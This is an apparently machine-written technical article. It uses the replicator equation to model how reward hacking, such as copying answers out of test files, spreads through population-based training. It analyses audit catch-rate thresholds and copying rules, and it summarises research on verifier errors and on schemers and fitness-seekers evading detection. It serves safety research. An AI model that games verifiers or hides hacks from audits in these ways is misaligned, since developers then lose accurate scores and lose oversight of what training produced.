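# The replicator equation as a model of how reward hacking spreads in population-based training

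## Population-based training, reward hacking and the replicator equation

Population-based training trains many copies of a neural network in parallel and periodically replaces the weights of low-scoring copies with those of high-scoring ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced it at DeepMind, in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, as a way to tune the settings of a training run during the run. If one copy scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the copying step can spread that behaviour through the population, or the behaviour can die out early. The simplest model of this process is the replicator equation, from the mathematics of biological evolution, in which a behaviour spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average.

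### How population-based training works

Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, in many small steps, each in a direction that improves some objective. The results depend on hyperparameters, which are settings that gradient descent doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. Before 2017, engineers mostly chose hyperparameters in one of two ways. They could try many settings in parallel and keep the best, which used most of the computation on settings that turned out badly. Or they could do one run after another, using earlier results to choose the next settings, which took a long time. Either way, a run usually kept one setting or one simple schedule throughout, although a learning rate that suits the start of training may not suit the end.

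Population-based training begins like the parallel approach and then lets the runs borrow from each other. Each run is a member of the population, with its own weights and hyperparameters, and each goes round the same loop of five functions:

1. *Step* makes a gradient update to the member's weights under its current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval* measures how well the member now performs.
3. *Ready* checks whether the member has trained long enough since its last change for a comparison to be worth making. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, where networks learned by trial and error to play games, this took between one and ten million actions.
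4. *Exploit* compares the member with the rest of the population. If the comparison goes badly, the member copies the weights and hyperparameters of a stronger one, the donor, over its own.
5. *Explore* follows only when a copy has taken place. It changes the copied hyperparameters a little, and training resumes.

Members do not wait for each other, and no central program directs them. They need only a shared store where each can read its peers' scores and weights. When training ends, the algorithm returns the weights of the highest-scoring member.

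Jaderberg and colleagues used two main rules for *exploit* in their game-playing experiments. Truncation selection ranks all members by score, and a member in the bottom 20% copies a donor drawn at random from the top 20%. If all 40 members of a population were compared at once, each of the eight lowest would copy the weights of one of the eight highest, and the 24 in between would continue unchanged. The other rule draws one peer at random and compares its last ten episodes (complete attempts at the task) with the member's own last ten, using Welch's t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would readily explain. The member copies the peer only if the peer's average is higher and the difference passes the test. When the gap in scores is only noise, truncation selection still overwrites the bottom fifth, while the t-test rule mostly leaves the population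 unchanged.

After a copy, *explore* either multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random for each, or redraws it from its initial range. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the new member starts with an exact copy of its donor's network. The two networks diverge from the next gradient update because they train with different hyperparameters and on different experience. The population therefore changes both through gradient descent, which alters every member continually, and through copying, which occasionally replaces one member's network with another's.

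The method is currently used for language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained populations of eight with a version that also copies the optimiser state, the running averages that the gradient method keeps.

### Training reward and selection score

Gradient descent and copying can use different numbers. Gradient updates increase the training reward within each member, while the selection score, which *eval* returns, determines which members copy which others. Jaderberg and colleagues allowed the two to differ, though they said the two should be correlated, and they considered this flexibility an advantage. For example, a translation model learns by gradient descent on a smooth measure of error, but researchers want to raise its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations and which gradient descent usually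 cannot optimise directly. Copying doesn't require a gradient, so it can use BLEU directly. In the game-playing experiments, however, both numbers came from the same source, because the selection score was the average reward over a member's last ten training episodes.

Both arrangements occur in language-model training. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated consumer apps by writing code, Xu and colleagues set the training reward to the fraction of checks an attempt passed, so passing three of four earned 0.75. For selection, they counted only the tasks in which every check passed. On Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, programming and other questions, they used the same verifier (an automatic checker that accepts or rejects an answer) for the training reward and the selection score, but on separate sets of tasks.

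### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score by a route that does not achieve, or harms, the intended goal. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. They compare two reward functions: a proxy, which is what training can measure, and a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

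J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy return while the true return falls.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 by the proxy and 1 in truth, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 by the proxy and 2 in truth, so a robot that follows the proxy would choose the worse of the two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no policy earns more than another by the proxy but less in truth, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen. This depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically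 or one of them is constant.

By that standard nearly every imperfect score is hackable, so knowing that a score is hackable does little to predict whether a given training run will find the hack. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that the condition is too restrictive and proposed a threshold instead. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than some reference policy. For a language model, a natural reference would be the model before reinforcement learning. The threshold is useful for judging how a whole run turned out. The pairwise definition is more useful for following a hack through a population, because copying depends on comparisons of scores and does harm whenever the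 donor has a higher score but a lower true return than the member copying it.

For example, suppose a coding task asks a model to write a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The verifier runs the function on twelve pairs, and the model can read the test file. A program that merely stores the twelve answers in a table passes every test and earns full reward, but it fails on almost any other pair. Now suppose some members of a population write programs that try to solve the task, and pass on 60% of tasks because some are hard, while other members copy answers out of the test file and pass on 90%. These are two variants, where a variant is a class of policies that behave alike for the purpose at hand. The score ranks the variant that exploits the verifier above the one that tries to solve the tasks.

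If the same flawed checker supplies both the training reward and the selection score, training and selection both favour the reward hack. Gradient descent strengthens it in any member that finds it, and copying passes it to members that never found it themselves. If only the training reward is flawed, members can still learn the hack individually, but it doesn't help them get copied, and they will be copied less if it lowers their selection score. If only the selection score is flawed, gradient descent doesn't push members towards the hack, so some member has to acquire it as a by-product of other learning before copying can spread it.

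A separate selection score therefore gives some protection, as long as it does not share the flaw. Jaderberg and colleagues similarly selected their image generators on a quality score computed with one image classifier and reported results with another, to avoid overfitting the published figure. Keeping separate tasks for selection gives weaker protection, because it catches a member that has memorised answers to the training tasks but not one that exploits a defect in a checker used for both sets. Xu and colleagues found such a defect in a puzzle benchmark and corrected it for their population experiments. The verifier for two families of arithmetic puzzles had accepted operators that the rules forbid.

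### The replicator equation

Let xᵢ be the share of variant i, meaning the fraction of the population that belongs to it, and let fᵢ be its payoff, the score on which selection acts. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + xₙfₙ.

The left side is the rate at which the share changes over time t. On the right side, f̄ is the population's average payoff, with each of the n variants weighted by its share. A variant's share grows while its payoff is above the average and shrinks while it is below.

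In the coding example, if 10% of members exploit the checker, with a payoff of 0.9, and 90% solve the task, with a payoff of 0.6, the average payoff is 0.63. The replicator equation uses only these shares and payoffs, not true return, to calculate how the shares change. The exploiting variant's share rises at a rate of 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.63) = 0.027 per unit of time, and the solving variant's share changes at 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.63) = −0.027, so the shares still sum to one.

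Taylor and Jonker (1978) derived the replicator equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals of type i and N the population size, so that type i's share is xᵢ = nᵢ/N. If each type grows at its own rate per head, rᵢ, then dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ, and the population grows at the average rate r̄. Differentiating nᵢ/N gives dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which follows from the definitions alone. Taylor and Jonker then take the substantive step of replacing growth rate with payoff.

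The replicator equation depends only on how each payoff differs from the average, so adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing. For the same reason, the equation can describe a population of fixed size, such as the one in population-based training, where each new copy replaces an existing member.

John Maynard Smith and George Price had proposed in 1973 that animal behaviour settles into evolutionarily stable strategies, which a small group behaving differently cannot profitably disturb. Nobody had worked out systematically how a population would change when it was away from such a state, and Taylor and Jonker set out to do so. They named two mechanisms that might drive the change. Individuals may switch to strategies that are doing well, or successful individuals may have more offspring, who behave as their parents did. Population-based training fits either description, because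 one can regard an overwritten member as a learner that has imitated a better one, or as a death followed by a birth.

Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund (1983) named the equation five years later. Sigmund (1984) explains in *A Survey of Replicator Equations* that the name borrows a word from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Dawkins used "replicator" for anything that can give rise to an open-ended series of copies and comes in variants whose properties affect how many copies there are. A file of network weights meets both conditions better than most animals do. Paul Weirich's encyclopedia entry *Replicator Dynamics* credits Taylor and Jonker with the first formulation. This is true for the theory of animal conflict, but Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the same differential equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical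 networks.

Carried over to population-based training, the terms correspond as follows.

| In the equation | In biology | In population-based training |
|---|---|---|
| i | a type or strategy | a variant, such as "exploits the checker" |
| xᵢ | frequency of the type | share of members that belong to the variant |
| fᵢ | fitness | payoff: the average selection score of the variant's members |
| f̄ | mean fitness | average selection score of the whole population |
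| growth of xᵢ | births in excess of the average | members of the variant act as donors more often than other members overwrite them |
| t | time | training time, during which members repeatedly reach *exploit* |

We use "mutation" to mean any change that turns a member of one variant into a member of another. Papers on population-based training use the word for the random change of hyperparameters after a copy. Multiplying a learning rate by 1.2 is not a mutation in our sense, because it doesn't immediately change the network's behavior, though the gradient updates that follow may well produce a mutation.

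The equation rests on four assumptions, and the first is a very large population. Shares can change smoothly only if each individual is a tiny fraction of the population, so Hofbauer and Sigmund require either an infinite population or that each xᵢ be read as an expected value over many populations. Jaderberg and colleagues used between 10 and 80 members for reinforcement learning. In a population of eight, one copy can change a share by 12.5 percentage points, and a hack that only one member has discovered disappears if a copy of another member replaces that member.

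Growth must also be proportional to payoff advantage, so that a variant twice as far above the average has twice the per-capita growth rate. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that imitation produces exactly this if individuals copy only those who do better, with a probability proportional to the gain. Truncation selection depends only on rank, not on the size of the payoff gap, so it is not yet clear whether it approximates proportional growth closely enough.

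The replicator equation also leaves out mutation. Taylor and Jonker assumed that each individual keeps one strategy for life and that its offspring use the same one. Since xᵢ multiplies the whole right-hand side, a variant that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, so the equation cannot explain how a reward hack first appears. This assumption seems the least realistic one for neural networks, because training changes their behaviour between one copy and the next.

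The last assumption is that inheritance is asexual, so each new individual is an exact copy of one parent. Sigmund conceded that this seems unnatural for animals, but argued that models with sexual reproduction keep the essential features in many important examples. The assumption holds for the 2017 algorithm at the moment of copying, when the overwritten member takes all its weights from a single donor.

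Weirich's list also includes random encounters between individuals. This condition matters when payoffs come from contests, such as those between animals or between networks that play against each other. It is unnecessary when each member works on its tasks alone, because a program's test results do not depend on the rest of the population.

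## What the equation predicts for a reward-hacking variant

### Two variants with fixed payoffs

Take a population with just two variants. The hacking variant has share x and payoff f_H, and the solving variant has share 1 − x and payoff f_S. The average payoff is x f_H + (1 − x) f_S. Subtracting it from f_H leaves (1 − x)(f_H − f_S), so the replicator equation for the hack becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_H − f_S).

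The hack spreads fastest when half the population has it. It spreads slowly while it is rare, because few members have it to pass on, and slowly again once it is nearly universal, because few members without it are left to overwrite.

Odds make the equation easier to solve. The odds of the hack, x/(1 − x), are the number of hacking members for each solving member, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A share of one half has log-odds of zero, 1% has about −4.6 and 99% has about +4.6. The log-odds change at a rate of (dx/dt)/[x(1 − x)], which cancels the awkward factor and leaves

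d/dt ln[x/(1 − x)] = f_H − f_S.

So the log-odds of the hack's share grow at exactly the payoff difference. If the payoffs stay fixed, with difference d, the log-odds rise in a straight line and the share follows an S-shaped logistic curve from its starting value x₀:

x(t) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − x₀)/x₀] e^(−dt)).

In the coding example, the hack earns 0.9 and the solving variant 0.6, so the hack's log-odds rise by 0.3 per unit of time. A hack that starts at 1% of the population reaches half after about 15 units and 99% after about 31. Starting at 0.1% delays the halfway point by fewer than 8 units. A smaller payoff advantage slows the spread much more. With payoffs of 0.61 and 0.60, the hack needs about 460 units to get from 1% to half. The sign of the payoff difference determines which variant wins, and its size affects only the speed. The equation doesn't specify how many training steps make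 up a unit of time, which depends on how often members copy each other. If copying is rank-based, the speed depends less on the size of the payoff difference.

Epidemiologists use the same straight line to track new variants of a virus. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* explains that if an old strain and a new one each grow exponentially, the log-odds of the new strain's frequency rise linearly, with a slope equal to the difference in growth rates. A regression on sequenced samples can therefore estimate this difference, which is the new strain's advantage. In *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, Gill, Jia and colleagues (2024) give a rule of thumb for variants of the COVID-19 virus: going from 10% to 90% of cases takes 4.4 days divided by the daily advantage. The same rule gives just under 15 time units in the coding example. Researchers who can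 tell which members of a population are hacking could make the same plot, and a bend in the line would indicate that the payoffs were changing.

The equation doesn't include true return, so true return can fall while the score rises. Suppose the hack scores 0.9 but has a true return of zero, and the solving variant's true return equals its score of 0.6. As the hack's share of the population grows from 1% to 99%, the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the average true return falls from 0.59 to 0.01. The share of a variant that scored 0.9 by solving the task better would follow the same curve.

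In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a matching result for a single model trained on a verifier's verdicts. They compare training in which every accepted answer is correct with training in which some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier responds identically in both cases, so the full training record (prompts, answers, rewards and gradients) has the same probability distribution, and no monitor that uses only that record can tell the cases apart. Their proof assumes that the record contains no evidence of correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. An engineer who reads the programs and notices a table of memorised answers supplies such evidence from outside.

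### When the solving variant is still learning

Fixed payoffs describe training poorly because gradient descent improves members between one copy and the next. A member that gets better at solving tasks stays in the solving variant, so its improvement counts as a change in payoff, not a mutation. The log-odds equation also covers changing payoffs, because at any moment the log-odds equal their starting value plus the payoff difference accumulated so far.

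Suppose the hack always earns 0.6, while solving members start at 0.3 and improve steadily to 0.9 over 20 units. The hack leads by 0.3 at the start, draws level at t = 10 and trails by 0.3 at t = 20. Its log-odds after t units have changed by

0.3t − 0.015t²,

which is greatest at t = 10, where it equals 1.5. A hack that starts at 5% therefore peaks near 19% and then declines. By t = 20 it is back at 5%, and if the solving variant holds its score of 0.9, the hack falls below 0.3% by t = 30.

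This result is encouraging because real skill overtakes the easy exploit's head start, but it depends heavily on how fast the skill develops. If the solving members make the same improvement over 100 units, the hack leads for 50 units instead of 10, gains 7.5 in log-odds and peaks at 99%. The solving variant still recovers in the equation, where a share can keep shrinking without reaching zero. But in a population of 20 networks, a 1% share is a fifth of a network, so copying would very probably have overwritten the last solving member before it became good enough to win.

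### Audits and frequency dependence

Developers can also change the hack's payoff deliberately. Suppose they audit the programs that pass the tests and give any hack they catch a score of zero. If c is the chance of catching a hack, its payoff drops from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − c), which equals the solving variant's 0.6 at c = 1/3. The hack dies out if the catch rate is higher than that, but still takes over, more slowly, if it is lower. At a catch rate of 20%, for example, its payoff is 0.72 and it takes 38 time units instead of 15 to grow from 1% to half the population.

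In general, the threshold catch rate is 1 − f_S/f_H, so it is highest early in training, when solving members score low. If hacking members score 0.9, audits must catch two thirds of the hacks when solving members score 0.3, but only one ninth when they score 0.8. False alarms raise the threshold because they also reduce the solving variant's payoff. When solving members score 0.6 and audits wrongly fail 10% of honest solutions, the catch rate has to exceed 40%. Harsher penalties lower the threshold. With the same solving score, a score of −1 for each caught hack and no false alarms, a catch rate of about 16% is enough.

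If the hack and the honest solution earn the same reward, the threshold is zero, and any audit that catches some hacks without failing honest solutions favors the honest solution. Moya and colleagues got results consistent with this when they trained a small language model. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers kept the model 95.2% correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them. However, their method used the audits to steer the gradient updates directly, which can do more than lowering a score.

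So far the catch rate has been fixed, but it may well depend on how common the hack is. If auditors learn to recognise a trick by seeing it repeatedly, a widespread hack is easier to catch than a rare one. In the simplest version, the catch rate equals the hack's share x, so the hack earns 0.9(1 − x). While the hack is rare, audits almost never catch it and it earns nearly 0.9, so it spreads. At a share of one third it earns 0.6, the same as the solving variant, and the shares stop changing. If chance pushes the hack's share above one third, its payoff drops below 0.6 and it shrinks back; below one third, it earns more than 0.6 and grows. Small deviations from one third shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every five units of time.

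This is called frequency dependence because a variant's payoff depends on the variants' shares of the population. A rest point is a state in which the shares stop changing. It is stable if a population that starts close to it stays close, and attracting if such a population also converges to it. The rest point at which hackers make up one third of the population is both stable and attracting. Both variants earn 0.6 there, so the average score is the same as it would be without hacking, even though the hackers produce nothing of value.

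Frequency dependence can also work the other way, if auditors spot hacks by contrast with honest work. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found signs of this when they asked language models to pick out the hacked transcripts in a set of 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them free of hacks. The best model of January 2026 scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several together. (These are macro F1 scores, which average a model's performance on hacked and benign transcripts, so they aren't directly comparable with the one-third threshold.) Detection improved as the proportion of benign transcripts in the group rose, so an auditor like this would become less effective as hacking spread.

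Suppose the catch rate is half the solving variant's share, so that audits catch about 50% of hacks when hacking is rare and almost none when it is universal. The hack's payoff is then 0.45 + 0.45x, which again equals 0.6 at a share of one third. The hack's share now falls if it is below one third and rises if it is above. A hack that starts at 5% dies out, and one that starts at 40% takes over. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this bistability. They show that, unless payoffs are always equal, two variants whose payoffs change linearly with the shares have only three possible outcomes: one variant always wins, the two coexist stably, or the winner depends on the starting shares. In the bistable case the solving variant is evolutionarily stable, with what they call an invasion barrier at one third. Timing therefore matters for developers, because audits that eliminate a rare hack cannot stop one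 that has already passed one third of the population.

Payoffs can also depend on the population because models compete with each other directly. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) applies the replicator equation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's choices between pairs of answers supply the reward. Models from two populations meet in pairs. Each model is either aligned or misaligned, and a judge splits one point between them. When an aligned model meets a misaligned one, the aligned model gets 1 − ε and the misaligned one gets ε, where ε allows for the judge's mistakes. If the judge splits the point about evenly whenever two models behave alike, aligned models score higher against any opponent and take over both populations. But if the judge dislikes one model's style so much that it gets less than ε even when both models are aligned,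 that model scores higher against an aligned opponent by being misaligned.

Mattsson concludes that a biased judge trains one population to be aligned and the other to be misaligned. This follows if the judge is biased only when comparing two aligned models. But Mattsson's stated condition also requires the bias between two misaligned models. With those payoffs, no pair of pure behaviours is stable, so the two populations would cycle between behaviours. Either way, a flaw in the judge changes which behaviour selection favours, even if the judge always picks an aligned model over a misaligned one.

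### Adding a variant that fails the task

Early in training, most members neither solve the task nor exploit the checker. Adding a failing variant with a payoff of zero changes how hacking looks from outside. Let 80% of members fail at the start, 19% solve the task with a payoff of 0.6 and 1% hack with a payoff of 0.9. Crediting only the solving variant with any true return, the equation gives:

| Time | Failing | Solving | Hacking | Average score | Average true return |
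|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 15% | 69% | 16% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1% | 48% | 51% | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Over the first five units of time, the average score more than quadruples, and most of the gain is real because solvers are replacing failures. The hack's share grows even faster in proportion, from 1% to 16%, but the hack still accounts for only about a quarter of the score. The solving variant's share stops growing shortly after t = 5, when the average score passes that variant's payoff of 0.6. From then on, true return falls while the score keeps rising, so anyone watching only the score would miss the decline.

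Moya and colleagues divide a model's answers in a similar way, into correct, hacked and rejected, and give an exact condition for the turn. Let p be the fraction of answers the verifier accepts and q the hacked fraction of those, so that correct answers make up p(1 − q) of the total. Correctness falls whenever

p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt.

The left side is the loss in correctness as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the gain as the verifier accepts more answers. This follows only from the definitions of p and q, so it also applies to shares of a population, with p as the share of members that aren't failing. It also explains why correctness tends to fall late. Once nearly every member passes, p can hardly rise, so any further growth in q reduces the share of correct answers.

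A similar gap opens in real training when the checker is weak. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. They compared its verdicts with those of a stronger panel of models. With a weak checker, which agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. With a checker that agreed 92% of the time, the two scores tracked each other closely, but the panel still rejected 15–21% of the criteria that the checker newly credited in medicine and 19–28% in science. Because the study trained single models rather than populations, it is not evidence that copying causes the gap.

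With any number of variants, the ratio of two variants' shares at time t is their starting ratio multiplied by e raised to the accumulated difference in their payoffs. If two variants always earn the same, their ratio never changes, whatever happens to the rest of the population. Suppose 30% of members solve the task, 30% hack and 40% fail, and that solving and hacking both earn 1. As the failures disappear, solvers and hackers each grow towards half of the population. Gradient descent inside a single network need not preserve the ratio, because correct and hacked answers depend on the same weights. Moya and colleagues' experiment on a language model contradicts the prediction that equal payoffs keep the ratio constant.

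Under the ratio formula, a variant with a share of zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. The formula also never reduces a positive share to zero, so selection can't completely remove a variant that is present. If audits push a hack down to one member in 10,000 and then stop, the equation predicts that it will return to half the population in about 31 units of time, given the original payoffs. A population of 40 networks would have lost the hack, and would remain free of it until some member found it again.

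### What counts as a variant

All these predictions take the list of variants as given, and they can mislead if one variant combines behaviours with different payoffs, because selection among those behaviours changes the variant's average payoff. Suppose "hacking" covers two exploits, a crude one that earns 0.4 and accounts for 19% of members, and an effective one that earns 0.9 and accounts for 1%. The remaining 80% solve the task and earn 0.6. Tracked as a single variant, hacking starts with an average payoff of about 0.43, well below that of solving, and its share falls from 20% to under 13% by t = 5. Its share then rises to 83% by t = 20, because the crude exploit has dwindled and the effective one has multiplied.

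Two members of the population may behave identically during training for different reasons. One may pass the tests because it follows instructions, and the other because it pursues a high score. The selection score depends only on behaviour, so both earn the same payoff as long as their behaviour matches.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, build a general account of AI training on this observation. Their unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a network that influences its actions. Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it produces earns reward, so we should expect training to produce patterns whose behaviour causes their own selection. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about a particular result. To estimate how strongly training selects for a motivation, they draw a causal graph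 that runs from the AI's actions through outcomes such as passing tests, to reward, and then to influence over the AI's behaviour once it is in use. They then ask how far pursuing the motivation's goal would also bring about that influence.

Three kinds of motivation are maximally fit in their basic graph. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to being selected, for its own sake. Schemers want something else, such as long-term power, and seek reward because being selected would help them get it later. Kludges are patchworks of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together produce high-reward behaviour. If the reward is flawed, the motivation that the developers intended is less fit than any of these, because an AI that declines to exploit the flaw gives up reward.

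In the replicator equation, schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges would have equal payoffs, so selection would leave their ratios unchanged. They differ in how they behave after training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a schemer to seek power once it is deployed and a fitness-seeker to keep following whatever incentives it finds locally, while a kludge could do almost anything, including carry on much as before. A developer can't tell from the scores which kind training has produced.

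Something other than selection must therefore decide between them, and Mallen and Shlegeris call the candidates "implicit priors". A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a patchwork, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers. Narrow habits need less reasoning, which favours kludges. Habits learned from human text before reinforcement learning also persist. Mallen and Shlegeris loosely compare the combination of priors and selection to Bayesian inference. The replicator equation makes the comparison quite exact, with starting ratios as the prior and accumulated payoff differences as the evidence. The analogy is limited because variants in population-based training are whole networks that overwrite one another, while cognitive patterns share a single network, and several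 can drive its behaviour at once.

Developers can make equal payoffs unequal by adding a test that separates the motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up by Mallen, considers "honest tests", which truthfully offer an AI control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker, which wants reward on the current task, should accept. An influence-seeker, which wants to stay in use, should decline, since accepting might get it replaced. Selecting against AIs that accept could leave those that are harder to detect. Suppose reward-seekers outnumber influence-seekers nine to one, and the tests lower the reward-seekers' payoff by 0.3. After 15 time units, influence-seekers outnumber reward-seekers ten to one, and the tests detect far fewer AIs.

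Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge several limits of the model. They note that many current AIs probably finish training without adopting hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them, which is the zero-share problem again. They also think it plausible that the path of training matters a great deal. An AI penalized for a crude hack early on may never try a subtler version that would escape detection, and in that case a single causal graph with fixed payoffs won't predict much. Developers also test AIs before release and adjust the training, which adds another round of selection with different criteria. And if future AIs do most of the work of designing their successors, they may deliberately shape their successors' motivations in ways the model can't capture.

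In the online discussion, Oliver Habryka criticized the model for leaving out reflection, meaning an AI's reasoning about its own goals. He expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. Mallen has since agreed that the omission is important and that reflection might even be the dominant cause. He also now expects cultural processes, in which AIs influence each other through shared memory and communication, to explain much of what AIs come to want. In the replicator equation, reflection that changed an AI's behavior would be a mutation, which the equation does not include.

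Other commenters questioned the priors. One objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Another argued that the first dangerous AIs will be far from optimal, so studying the priors would be more useful than studying what is maximally fit, and added that companies already shape motivations with written descriptions of the desired character, a method that has little to do with reward. Mallen partly agreed, but replied that the causal graph can include such methods because it doesn't assume that reward is the only route to influence. Another question was what happens if an AI keeps learning while in use. The answer was to choose a particular time and ask what has gained influence by then. When payoffs keep changing, predictions from the replicator equation also have to be tied to a particular time, since the hack that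 peaked at 19% and then declined would look like a success at t = 10 and a failure at t = 30.

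## How copying in population-based training departs from the equation

### Truncation selection uses only rank

Truncation selection uses scores only to rank the members. Take the earlier population of 40, in which all members compare scores at once and each of the bottom eight copies a random donor from the top eight. There are as many copies as donors, so each donor is copied once on average. A variant therefore gains, on average, one member for each member it has in the top fifth, and loses every member it has in the bottom fifth:

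expected change in number = members in the top fifth − members in the bottom fifth.

The size of the payoff appears nowhere in this formula. Doubling every score would leave the ranking, and so the copying, exactly as before.

Suppose one member has a hack that always ranks first. That member is one of eight donors, so in an average round the hack gains one copy. If every round matches the average, the number of members with the hack grows from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. The hack then fills all the donor places, and each further round adds eight members, taking it to 16, 24, 32 and 40. It takes over in seven rounds, whether it outscores the other members by 1% or by 100%. Under the replicator equation, a hack that earns 0.61 against 0.60 takes 30 times as long to spread as one that earns 0.90 against 0.60.

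Chance can delay the hack's spread. Each of the eight lowest members has a 7/8 chance of picking a donor without the hack, so the probability that none of them copies the hack in the first round is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. But copying never overwrites the top-ranked member, so a hacking member that always ranks first can still be copied in the next round.

During the first six rounds, the log-odds of the hack's share rise by 0.7 to 1.0 per round, which would look like a nearly straight line when plotted against time. Here the copying rule determines the slope, so a steep line is not evidence that the hack has a large advantage.

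A solving variant that improves slowly also has only seven rounds to overtake the hack. The 2017 game-playing experiments had one to ten million actions between comparisons, so seven rounds would be 7 to 70 million actions. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) traces the method's greediness to this kind of problem, in which members don't survive long enough to escape poor local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The version it describes replaces 25% of the population at each step. In a population of 40, the number of members with the hack would then go from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 26, 36 and 40, which again takes seven rounds.

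*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical analysis of population-based training, assumes a different rule, in which members choose donors with probability proportional to e^F, where F is the donor's score. If every member chooses a donor in every round and the population is large, the odds of the hack grow by a factor of e^(f_H − f_S) per round, so the log-odds rise by exactly the payoff difference, as in the replicator equation. The equation therefore describes this form of population-based training very well, but not the form that Jaderberg and colleagues used.

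### Copying after a significance test

The t-test rule compares members in pairs, which is closer to the kind of imitation that produces the replicator equation. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) shows that such imitation still produces the equation when the payoffs are noisy results of single games, but not when the probability of copying depends nonlinearly on the payoff difference.

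The t-test rule is nonlinear in this sense. Welch's test divides the difference between two averages by a measure of their noise:

t = (peer's average − member's average) / √(s²_peer/10 + s²_member/10),

where each s² is the variance of one member's last ten scores. At the usual 5% significance level, t must exceed about 2.1 if the two members are about equally variable. A small difference therefore rarely leads to copying, while a large one nearly always does.

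The difference in reward needed to trigger copying depends on how noisy the rewards are. Suppose each episode is one coding task, which a member either passes or fails. If one member passes 90% of tasks with a hack and another passes 60% by solving them, a t-test on 10 tasks each typically gives a t of about 1.6, so the solving member usually keeps its weights. With 100 tasks each, t would be about 5, and the solving member would nearly always copy the hacking one. If the hack passed 61% of tasks, a typical comparison would need about 18,000 tasks each to reach significance.

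With two variants whose scores don't change over time, the hack's share still follows an S-shaped curve. Let p be the chance that a solving member copies a hacking peer when it compares itself with one, and q the chance that a hacking member copies a solving peer. The hack's share x then grows at a rate of x(1 − x)(p − q), which is the replicator equation with p − q in place of the payoff difference. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a simpler pairwise rule, the binary tournament, on their image generators. Under this rule, a member copies a random peer whenever the peer's score is higher. If the scores are exact and the hack's is higher, p is 1 and q is 0, so the size of the margin again doesn't affect the growth rate.

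The formula for t also implies that a hack with steady scores spreads more easily than an honest policy with the same average but more variable scores. Suppose a member averages 0.5 over ten episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and two peers both average 0.75. The honest peer's scores also have a standard deviation of 0.3, so t is about 1.9, which is too low for the member to copy it. The hacking peer scores 0.75 every time, so t is about 2.6. This is high enough for copying, even though the threshold rises to about 2.3 when only one member's scores vary.

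This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result, and it assumes that hacks score more steadily than honest work. That is plausible for an exploit that makes the checker accept anything, but less so for one that works on only some tasks. Steady scores also make the hack easier to replace, because their low variance raises t in the same way when the hack is compared with a higher-scoring peer.

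### Chance in small populations

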